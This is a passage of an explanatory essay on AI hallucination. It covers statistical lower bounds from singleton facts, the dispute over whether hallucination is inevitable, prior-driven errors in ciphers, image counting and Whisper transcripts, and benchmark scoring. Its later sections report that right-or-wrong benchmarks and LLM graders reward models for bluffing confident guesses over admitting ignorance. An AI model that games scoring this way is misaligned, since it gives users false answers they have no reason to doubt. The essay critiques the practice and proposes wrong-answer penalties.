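| 1,000 | 2.42 | no limit (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | about 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | about 0.18 |

At 1,000 examples, the allowance for sampling is too large to leave a useful number, so the result doesn't show that a model with little data is safe. The common summary that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations slightly overstates the minimum.

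At 100 million examples, the lower limit of 18% on a calibrated model's error rate is close to the highest that anyone could prove, because a simple learner comes near it. This learner memorises every answer in its training data. On unfamiliar questions, it says "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most about 20%. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore between 18% and about 20%.

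That learner also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A base model learns how often people say it about a given question, which may not match what the model itself doesn't know. If the source nearly always gives a date for people like Kalai, a model that imitates the source will nearly always give one too.

The theorem assumes that each right answer is random and independent of the others. Training then reveals nothing about a missing answer, so the proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, can treat that answer as if it were drawn at random after training. But many real facts are related. A person's surname is a clue to their nationality, and their job is a clue to their age, so a model can often do better than a random guess. The theorem also assumes that users ask questions in the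 same proportions as the training text, but a person may ask a chatbot mostly about neighbours and colleagues.

### Facts the limit covers and facts it doesn't

Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. Models rarely get them wrong. A calibrated base model should make errors on facts that appear only once, such as the many dates of birth and death found only in a single obituary, or details recorded only in the minutes of a town meeting.

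Books and articles don't fit the pattern. Authors want readers, so they list their publications on websites, in CVs and in later papers, and the singleton rate for publications should be low. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but the singleton theorem can't confirm it. The theorem does imply that invented references aren't statistically necessary.

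Kalai and Vempala draw the same conclusion about arithmetic, where a model can learn rules that cover cases it has never seen. They also see no clear statistical reason for a model to add false details when it summarises a document, since it can check the summary against the document. A mathematical proof that hallucination is unavoidable therefore does not explain errors in summaries.

### What more data does to the singleton rate

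Collecting more text brings in more people, places and events, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the singleton rate to zero. It would do so if the world contained a fixed list of facts, because every fact would eventually appear twice. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a few items are very common and most are rare, and that a constant share of the items then appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Developers also raise the singleton rate when they remove duplicate documents from the training text, which they do on a large scale.

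The singleton rate can fall even when the share of items that appear only once stays constant, because the rate divides the number of singletons by the number of examples, not the number of items. If half of the people in a collection appear just once, however large the collection is, and a hundred times as much text contains fifty times as many people, then the number of singletons rises fiftyfold and the number of examples a hundredfold, so the singleton rate halves. More data helps in this case, but halving the limit takes a hundred times as much. More data also doesn't help with facts that nobody has written down.

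### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough for them to control every fact in the training data. They first trained programs that predict each item from the one before it, using lists of films' actors, titles, directors, genres and years. As they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often each film appeared, the share of false statements rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

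That is half the rise expected if the error rate equalled the singleton rate. This is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration also rose and the limit subtracts it. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to which quantities should rise or fall together, because the exact relationship varied a great deal between models. They did not check whether the inequality held.

They then trained four small neural language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on thousands of invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. The researchers also tested the theory's other claim, that a less calibrated model can hallucinate less. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about those people. In the smallest T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, hallucinations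 fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on questions about particular facts stayed about the same, though it would have improved slightly with ordinary training.

The same late repetition increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples early in training reduced them by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The experiments are good evidence that rare facts cause hallucinations in small models, but weaker evidence that repetition is a remedy. All four models have fewer than a billion weights, and nobody outside the company can count the singletons in a commercial model's training data. The test is also not fully independent of the theory. The published paper names its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and employers match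 those of Kalai and Vempala.

### The dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala write that readers should not take hallucination to be inevitable, despite the word "must" in their title. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that it is. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a "ground truth function", which assigns the correct output to every input. They prove that no model that runs on a computer can learn every such function, and conclude that any model used as a general problem solver will sometimes hallucinate.

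*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) traces proofs of this kind to a diagonal argument. The argument starts with a numbered list of all possible models and a numbered list of questions. It then defines the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. Better training can't prevent this, because the list already includes every model that training could produce.

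The argument is sound, but it gives no error rate. A model could be wrong about questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for ever, making infinitely many mistakes, and still be right about almost everything. The argument is therefore consistent with the claim in the 2025 paper's title that hallucinations are inevitable but can become negligibly rare. It also does not show that anybody would ask the questions a model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues also describe particular tasks that models with limited computing time should fail, and they test real models on them. Those tests are more relevant to a chatbot's users than the general theorem.

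*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that a model can't eliminate its own hallucinations by reasoning step by step, so developers need outside aids such as search tools and human checks. These aids are useful, but the theorem is a poor argument for them. A model joined to a search program with a fixed set of documents is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument should apply to it too.

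Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by describing a system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It answers the questions in its database and any well-formed sum, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The system is consistent with their own theorem because it is badly calibrated, in the sense that its output looks nothing like ordinary text. They therefore claim that hallucinations are inevitable only for calibrated base models.

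Much of the disagreement is over whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a model seems to fail if it declines to answer when the truth function gives an answer, because the two don't match. Kalai and colleagues treat declining as valid, which is closer to ordinary usage, since a person who admits ignorance has not said anything false. But Xu and colleagues limited their claim to general problem solvers, and Kalai and colleagues' database is far from being one.

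Neither theorem sets a minimum error rate for the assistants people use. Post-training can make a model less calibrated in a helpful way, by moving probability from guesses to "I don't know", and search can supply facts missing from the training text. Assistants still guess, however. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion instead of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame such guessing on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

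### Breadth against validity

The database avoids falsehoods by saying very little. Kalai and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) proved that, for many classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

These results concern a game in which an opponent secretly chooses a language, here meaning an infinite set of strings, from a collection the player knows. The opponent reveals strings from the language one at a time, and after each one the player must produce a string that belongs to the language and has not yet appeared among the examples. Suppose the strings are numbers, the examples so far are 8, 24 and 40, and the language is either the multiples of 8 or all the even numbers. Offering only multiples of 8 is safe but may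 miss three-quarters of the language, while trying 10 could cover more of it but may be wrong. The next few examples will probably settle which language it is in this easy case, but in harder collections no number of examples ever does.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player can still succeed in one sense if the collection is countable, meaning that its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There is a method that makes only finitely many errors before getting every string right, but its correct strings may make up a vanishing share of the language. Kleinberg and Wei later found a method that covers half of any language in a countable collection, in a suitable sense of "half". No method can guarantee more, because the opponent's examples may use up the other half. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on how much of the language the method must cover.

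In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (July 2026), Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang changed the rules so that the player may keep making errors forever, as long as they stay below a set rate. They found that for some collections, no player can guarantee to eventually stop making errors, but a player can guarantee an error rate that shrinks to zero. They also proved that for any rate, say 5%, there is a collection for which a player can keep errors to that rate but no lower. For some collections, no method can guarantee even one correct string.

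Panigrahi and colleagues prove that accepting more errors does not always let a player cover more of the language. In one of their collections, a player can eventually avoid errors while covering a vanishing share of the language, and no method can guarantee a larger share, however many errors it is allowed. They also point out that a player can achieve a low error rate by repeating a few safe strings, even if a large fraction of the distinct strings it produces are wrong. Similarly, if most of a chatbot's users asked the same easy questions, its error rate could make it look more accurate than it is across different questions.

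These results don't give the error rate of a real chatbot. The player in the game is never asked a question and cannot say "I don't know", and the examples never contain a mistake. The collections that force errors to continue are also uncountable, so they must include languages that no finite set of rules could describe. For languages that people can define by rules, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result still applies, and the player can stop making errors after finitely many. But the result sets no general limit on how many examples the player needs before the errors stop.

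## Why systems replace the unusual with the likely

A model can't work out a birthday that its training text never mentions, but speech recognisers and translation programs have an easier task because they are given the recording or the foreign sentence. They still sometimes produce fluent text that doesn't match this input, often by replacing something unusual with something common. The cause is the *prior*, which is the probability a system gives each possible output before it uses the input. A good prior helps a system interpret unclear input, but it also makes the system less likely to produce rare outputs, even when they are correct.

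### How a common phrase beats a rare one

For decades, engineers built speech recognisers around a formula that follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence with expectations:

$$P(\text{words}\mid\text{sound})\ \propto\ P(\text{sound}\mid\text{words})\times P(\text{words})$$

The left side is the probability that the speaker said certain words, given the sound that reached the microphone. The first term on the right is the probability that those words would produce that sound. The second is the prior, the probability that anyone would say those words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the recogniser only needs to compare the product of the two right-hand terms for different phrases.

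Suppose a speaker says "grey tape", which sounds almost the same as "great ape". In this example, with invented numbers, the sound fits "grey tape" three times as well, but people say "great ape" ten times as often:

| Phrase | P(sound given phrase) | P(phrase) | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey tape | 0.6 | 0.00001 | 0.000006 | 23% |
| great ape | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 77% |

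The recogniser writes "great ape", although the sound favoured "grey tape", which is what the speaker said. If a cleaner recording fitted "grey tape" 30 times as well as "great ape", the right phrase would be the more likely one, at 75%. On a noisy street, the sound might fit both phrases equally, so the probabilities would depend only on the prior, and "great ape" would get 91%.

If these numbers are accurate, a system that always writes "great ape" for this sound will be right 77% of the time, and no other rule can do better without more information. But every error affects someone who said the less common phrase. A zookeeper would rarely see the error, while an assistant in a hardware shop would see it often. More context can help by changing the prior, since "tape" is far more likely than "ape" after the words "seal the box with".

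Most advanced speech recognisers now use a single network to turn sound into text, without a separate program for each of the two terms. This network may never multiply two probabilities, but the formula still describes the problem it has to solve, so its errors should follow the same pattern.

### A puzzle with only one right answer

The prior should make no difference when only one output fits the input, because the evidence term is zero for every other output. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that the prior would influence language models anyway. A neural network rarely learns the evidence term perfectly, so it gives wrong answers some probability, and the prior then favours those that look like ordinary text.

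One test of this used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "cat" becomes "png". A person decodes a message by moving every letter back 13 places, whether the message is sensible or absurd.

The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site as their likely outputs. To make unlikely ones, they swapped some of the words for others of the same length and then shuffled the order. They also checked that the coded versions of the likely and unlikely sentences were about equally improbable as text, so that any difference in accuracy would come from the answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones. It showed the same weakness on other tasks with a single right answer:

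| Task for GPT-4 (2023) | Likely output | Unlikely output |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The mistakes are good evidence for this explanation. In another test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each sentence to a similar but implausible one, so that a correct answer might mention a bridge of "their owl" or working with "otters". GPT-4 wrote "their own" and "others" instead. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the expected word more often than the correct one. The same tendency is useful when the odd word is a typing error.

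When a cipher was rare in GPT-4's training data, its answers depended almost entirely on the prior. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Given a sentence about a university professor in a cipher with a shift of 10, it answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. It had learned so little about that cipher that the input hardly constrained its answer, so it produced a famous quotation, which is among the most likely English texts.

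These results are for two June 2023 models that had to answer without writing out any steps. McCoy and colleagues claimed that unlikely outputs are harder for language models, not that models can never produce them.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) put the claim to a harder test by repeating some of the experiments on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was slightly wider, at 45 points compared with 38. Errors fell by more than four-fifths on the most likely outputs but only about two-fifths on the least likely.

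The preview version of o1 also did nearly as well on rare tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words, as on common ones, such as using the first letters. It got 99.9% of the rare kind right and 100% of the common kind. But it wrote far more hidden notes for the rare kind, so those tasks still took more work. When the researchers made some tasks harder, its accuracy on the rare versions again fell behind its accuracy on the common ones.

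In December 2024, Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, texts coded by shifting each letter three places. It decoded all 25 texts made of English words but only 28% of the 25 made of nonsense words. They think the model had memorised how common words look in code, which is a different explanation from a preference for likely outputs. Their encoding test supports this. The correct output in that test is gibberish for both kinds of text, so a preference for likely outputs shouldn't favour either, yet GPT-4o scored 64% on English and 4% on nonsense. Memorised words and a strong preference for likely outputs probably both contribute to the gap in decoding.

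Stating the rule correctly didn't close that gap. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a table of letter substitutions before its answer, every valid table was correct. But on the nonsense texts with a shift of 3, its answers were right only 6% of the time, averaged over encoding and decoding. Reasoning models also have trouble with unusual strings when the ciphers are harder. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had high rates of wrongly decoded names on two such ciphers.

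### Rabbits with four ears

In *CounterCount*, a more recent test of the prior, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of realistic images that differ in one countable feature. One picture might show an ordinary rabbit and the other the same rabbit with four ears. The team asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to count the ears (or legs, or wheels).

By majority vote, people who saw the images for a few seconds correctly answered 98.9% of the ordinary ones and 97.5% of the altered ones. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered images, the model gave the usual number. A model that was just bad at counting would have spread its errors over other numbers too. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

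Unlike the slightly ambiguous sound in the "grey tape" example, these pictures are clear. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models' internal activity contained some of the information needed for the right count, but that the models gave it too little weight. When an animal was missing a leg, the models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22–36% when it had an extra part. In an ordinary photograph, a leg that doesn't show is probably hidden behind another, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model trained on such photographs to treat the leg as present.

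Larger models did better within most model families, but the best score on altered images was still only 64.6%. Warning the models that some images had been edited raised their average score by 4.3 points. Alzahrani and colleagues also tested written-out reasoning in four models, none of them among the largest commercial systems, and it raised their average by 3.8 points. The main tests ran with reasoning switched off, so they may understate what the commercial models can do. Even so, the small gain is a reason not to assume that reasoning removes the influence of the prior as easily as it solves ciphers.

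Some similar-looking failures have a different cause. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. The models often failed, and they did worse on more repetitive strings, even though repetition makes a string easier to predict. The researchers attribute this to how the models track position. To find the next symbol, a model seems to look for an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written, and a repetitive string contains many such passages.

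### Sentences that nobody spoke

The right transcript of a silent recording is blank, but a speech recogniser that has learned to treat words as likely may write some anyway. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, a recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, on nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 Americans. Some of them had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments, most about a sentence long.

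The researchers ran the audio segments through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023 and checked by hand the passages that differed between the runs. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper had added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses inventions that were the same in both runs. After a speaker said that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" In a segment about rescuing a cat, it added a blood-soaked stroller.

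Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Some described violence, some gave people false relationships or illnesses, and some imitated a broadcaster or sent the reader to a website. These inventions are also harder to detect than an ordinary mishearing. A reader can guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins" but has no reason to doubt a plausible extra sentence.

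The pattern fits the formula because no phrase matches a long pause well, so the prior has more influence on the recogniser's output. Segments with invented text contained more silence or background noise on average. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of segments from other speakers. A stroke patient is unlikely to say "Thank you for watching", but online videos often end with it. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that such phrases come from the videos in OpenAI's data.

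By December 2023, Whisper was inventing text in only 12 of the 187 segments, probably because of an update the month before. Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no text in any of them. The comparison favours these recognisers, because the researchers had chosen segments where Whisper had failed. But it shows that a recogniser can process the same pauses without inventing text.

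Later researchers tested Whisper on recordings without speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes the text Whisper produced for noises and natural sounds, and lists the most common invented phrases so that other programs can filter them out. According to a summary of that work in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of the recordings, often a phrase from subtitles or a note of applause. This figure doesn't mean that Whisper had become worse since the interviews, because nearly every interview segment contained speech and a blank transcript was rarely the right answer.

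A larger version of Whisper doesn't necessarily invent less text. Aparin, Popov and colleagues tested two versions on another collection of recordings without speech in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The small version invented text for 73% of the recordings and large-v3 for 87%. By adjusting the network's internal activity as it ran, they cut these rates to 14% and 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. Whisper can therefore transcribe speech well without inventing so much text.

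Newer recognisers have the problem too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them (Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR) produced text for 25–29% of recordings that contained only noise. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, but its developers also built the test, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) says that developers train other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which could pass on its invented text. But Distil-Whisper, which was trained on such transcripts, is less prone to inventing text in long recordings than Whisper, according to *Calm-Whisper*.

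### Translating nonsense and guessing gender

A translation program combines evidence from the foreign sentence with a prior that favours fluent text in the target language. If the input is nonsense, it provides little evidence, so the prior largely determines the output. In 2018, people found that typing "dog" repeatedly into Google Translate, with the source language set to Maori, produced an English passage about the end of the world. The Bible exists in more languages than almost any other book, so religious text may have made up much of the program's Maori training data.

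An ordinary sentence can also lack information that its translation requires. The Turkish pronoun "o" means "he", "she" or "it", so "o bir doktor" fits "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" equally well. The translator has to choose a pronoun in English, and the prior determines which one.

Suppose 70% of the doctors in the program's training text are men. A program that always picks the more likely translation will write "he" every time, so its output will be more lopsided than the text it learned from. If it sampled instead, it would match the 70% but still be guessing each doctor's gender. In December 2018, Google began showing both a feminine and a masculine translation for some Turkish phrases. That works for a single sentence, but someone translating a whole novel needs one version, so the program has to look for clues in the rest of the text.

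### Why chatbots miscounted letters

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The error starts before the language model runs, when a program splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. If the program splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two numbers and no letters. In tests for *SyntaxBench* (2026), a token covered an average of 3.2 characters of English and 1.9 characters of a random string.

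Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. A model can learn from its training text how each token is spelled. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and both got more than 99% right. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could store the number of r's in every token and add those numbers to get an exact count.

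Models that answer at once often fail to do this. In *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on the letters in words, models averaged 50.3%. Their counting errors depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split into tokens, so tokens can't be the whole explanation. The prior also seems to contribute to the errors. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small models from the Gemma and Qwen families gave the same count, usually 1, for nearly every word. GPT-4 was more accurate when the right count was a common number such as 100 than a rarer one such as 83.

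A model can work around tokenization by writing out its reasoning. When it writes "s, t, r, a, w" and so on, each letter gets its own token, and the model can keep a running count.

A correct answer about "strawberry" proves less than it used to. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows leading chatbots of November 2025 answering that question correctly but making mistakes with misspelt and made-up words. It also presents signs that developers had trained newer models on the question. The examples are hand-picked screenshots, so they don't give an error rate.

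The prior can even interfere with letters that a model has already written down. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) includes the notes of a model that had to count the r's in "strawberrry", spelled with an extra r. The model listed the letters correctly and counted four r's. It then raised the possibility that the user had meant the normal spelling, and incorrectly gave the number of r's in that spelling as two.

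### Which of these errors more data can cure

"Grey tape" will stay rarer than "great ape" however much text a developer collects. More text only gives the recogniser a more accurate estimate of how rare it is. Recordings of more voices and accents can help, because they train the recogniser to tell the two phrases apart by sound.

Developers can make the missing training data for several of these errors. A short program can produce millions of practice messages in any shift cipher. Recordings of traffic or an empty room, each paired with a blank transcript, can teach a speech recogniser when to write nothing, whereas another million hours of subtitled video might only make it more likely to transcribe such sounds as thanks to the viewers. Ordinary photographs show rabbits with two ears, so a model needs altered photographs to learn to count ears. KataGo's developers tried this approach with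 ring-shaped groups, and their program learned to handle familiar rings but still lost to new variations. Similarly, training an image model on one kind of altered animal may not help much with others.

Extra data is a roundabout way to fix letter counting. A model that spells the word out, or runs a one-line program, can count letters in words that no one has written before.

No amount of training data can supply a word that a passing lorry drowned out, or a doctor's sex when the Turkish text doesn't state it. As with birthdays that appear only once in the training text, the system can only guess. It could instead offer both translations, or leave a marked gap in the transcript. A doctor who finds a gap where a patient named a drug can ask the patient again, but would have no reason to ask if the system had invented a name.

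## Why training and tests reward a guess over "I don't know"

The usual accuracy measure for speech recognition counts a missing word and a wrong word as one error each. When noise drowns out a word, a recogniser therefore gains nothing by leaving a gap, while a guess will sometimes be right. Most tests of language models have the same flaw, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations survive post-training, which is supposed to reduce them.

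### How right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering scores higher whenever $p$ is above zero. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. A guessed birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so over 10,000 birthday questions, a model that guesses every time would earn about 27 points and state more than 9,900 false dates.

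The proof by Kalai and colleagues also covers a model that cannot tell which answer is right. If the list of plausible answers is finite and at least one is correct, their chances of being correct add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a chance above zero, and giving it scores better on average than abstaining. The same holds for a model with web search when the search finds nothing useful. Watson guessed "Toronto" under a similar rule, because leaving the answer blank would also have lost its bet.

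A model can learn to guess even if it has no information about how a test is scored, because developers use test scores to choose training data, network designs and the version they release. If a change makes a model answer "I don't know" more often, its accuracy usually falls, and the developers have a reason to drop the change.

Scores can also be used directly in training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems used both as a test and for reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model answers the same problem several times, and training reinforces the replies that score above the group's average.

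Suppose that two of a model's ten replies are right, five are wrong and three are "I don't know". If a right answer scores one and any other reply scores zero, the average is 0.2. Training makes replies that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so it discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. Only an attempt can be right, so the model gradually attempts more. If none of the ten replies is right, they all score zero and training has nothing to reinforce, so the model doesn't learn to abstain even from problems it can never solve. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the average in the first example would fall to −0.3, and the "I don't know" replies, at zero, would become more likely.

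### A survey of ten popular tests

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scoring is in ten *benchmarks*, standard tests that developers use to compare models, drawn from four influential leaderboards. Nine of the ten mark each response, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts; and SWE-bench, where a model has to repair faulty software.

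The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a guess may score higher than an honest "I don't know". Under the grading instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4.

Kalai and colleagues chose their ten benchmarks for influence, which is sensible because developers try hardest to raise the scores that people look at. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reports that four other well-known benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining. Ten is still a small sample, and less prominent tests can give credit for recognizing that a question has no known answer. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim run from an explosion, and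 the correct answer to who probably planted the bomb is that nobody can tell.

Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would be perfectly calibrated. They add that language models grade many of these tests and sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct, which rewards bluffing even more.

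### Penalties that match a confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. For a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5/0.5, or 1 point. For 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and for 0.9 it is 9 points. The September 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which doesn't follow from its own formula. The *Nature* version has 3.

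Suppose two models with the same knowledge take a 100-question test. Both are certain of the answers to 50 questions and get them right. On another 20, their best guess has a 60% chance of being right, and on the last 30 it has a 10% chance. One model answers every question and gets 65 right and 35 wrong, while the other answers only the 50 it is certain about.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that always answers | Model that answers only when certain |
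|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | −40 | 50 |
| 9 | −250 | 50 |

The guesser wins by 15 points if wrong answers carry no penalty, but loses by 20 if each one deducts a point. The cautious model could also have scored higher under that penalty by answering the 20 questions on which it had a 60% chance of being right. It would have got 12 right and 8 wrong, raising its score to 54.

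Examiners have long subtracted marks for wrong answers, as in India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues suggest that AI researchers state the penalty in each question and build it into the established benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence beside hundreds of tests that reward guessing. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for choosing whether to behave like the guesser or the cautious model in the table. Stating it allows one model to do well at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers.

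### Two small OpenAI models on the same questions

Real models can differ in much the same way as the two in the table. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which a certain man was vice president. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, with a small version of GPT-5:

| Share of all questions | o4-mini | Small GPT-5 model |
|---|---|---|
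| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would put o4-mini above the GPT-5 model, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and the GPT-5 model −4. Even the GPT-5 model should have abstained more, because it was wrong on 54% of the questions it answered.

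For the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison again to test whether o4-mini's lead came from knowledge or from guessing. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When they told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% right, slightly ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Forcing it to guess added about 6 points of right answers and 56 points of wrong ones, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

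Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple check on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and if they didn't, it abstained. Here the models received no information about scoring:

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score at penalty 1 without check | Score at penalty 1 with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
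| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy and raised the penalised score in all four models. A company that advertises accuracy would have a reason to reject it.

Before reasoning models appeared, researchers had already noticed the shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared older and newer models from several families, including OpenAI's GPT series. Larger models, and those with more training in following instructions, gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, so wrong answers formed a larger share of their failures. Suppose an older model gets 40 questions right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 40, while a newer one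 gets 65 right, gets 30 wrong and avoids 5 (the numbers are invented). The newer model fails less often but gives 50% more wrong answers. The models in the study are now several generations old, so it is evidence of how the problem developed but not of how current models behave.

### When a guess is worth having

A model that abstains too often is useless. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions in the second run. Those questions are much harder than most of what people ask, but a user who kept getting "I don't know" might well switch to a chatbot that gave answers. Companies that train on users' ratings may also find that users rate confident replies more highly.

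The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does $L$ times as much harm as a right one does good, the formula gives a threshold of $L/(1+L)$. A bad suggestion does little harm to someone trying to remember the name of a film, so $L$ might be 0.1, and a chatbot should answer even when it is only 10% sure. For a drug dose, $L$ might be 99, and the threshold would then be 99%. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that models should never make up facts but that an attempt which may fail is useful in other work, such as programming. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

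A model that is unsure of an exact answer could also give a less precise one, instead of guessing or saying "I don't know". If asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, it could reply "some time in autumn", which would be true and might be enough. Most scoring schemes have no good way to reward such an answer.

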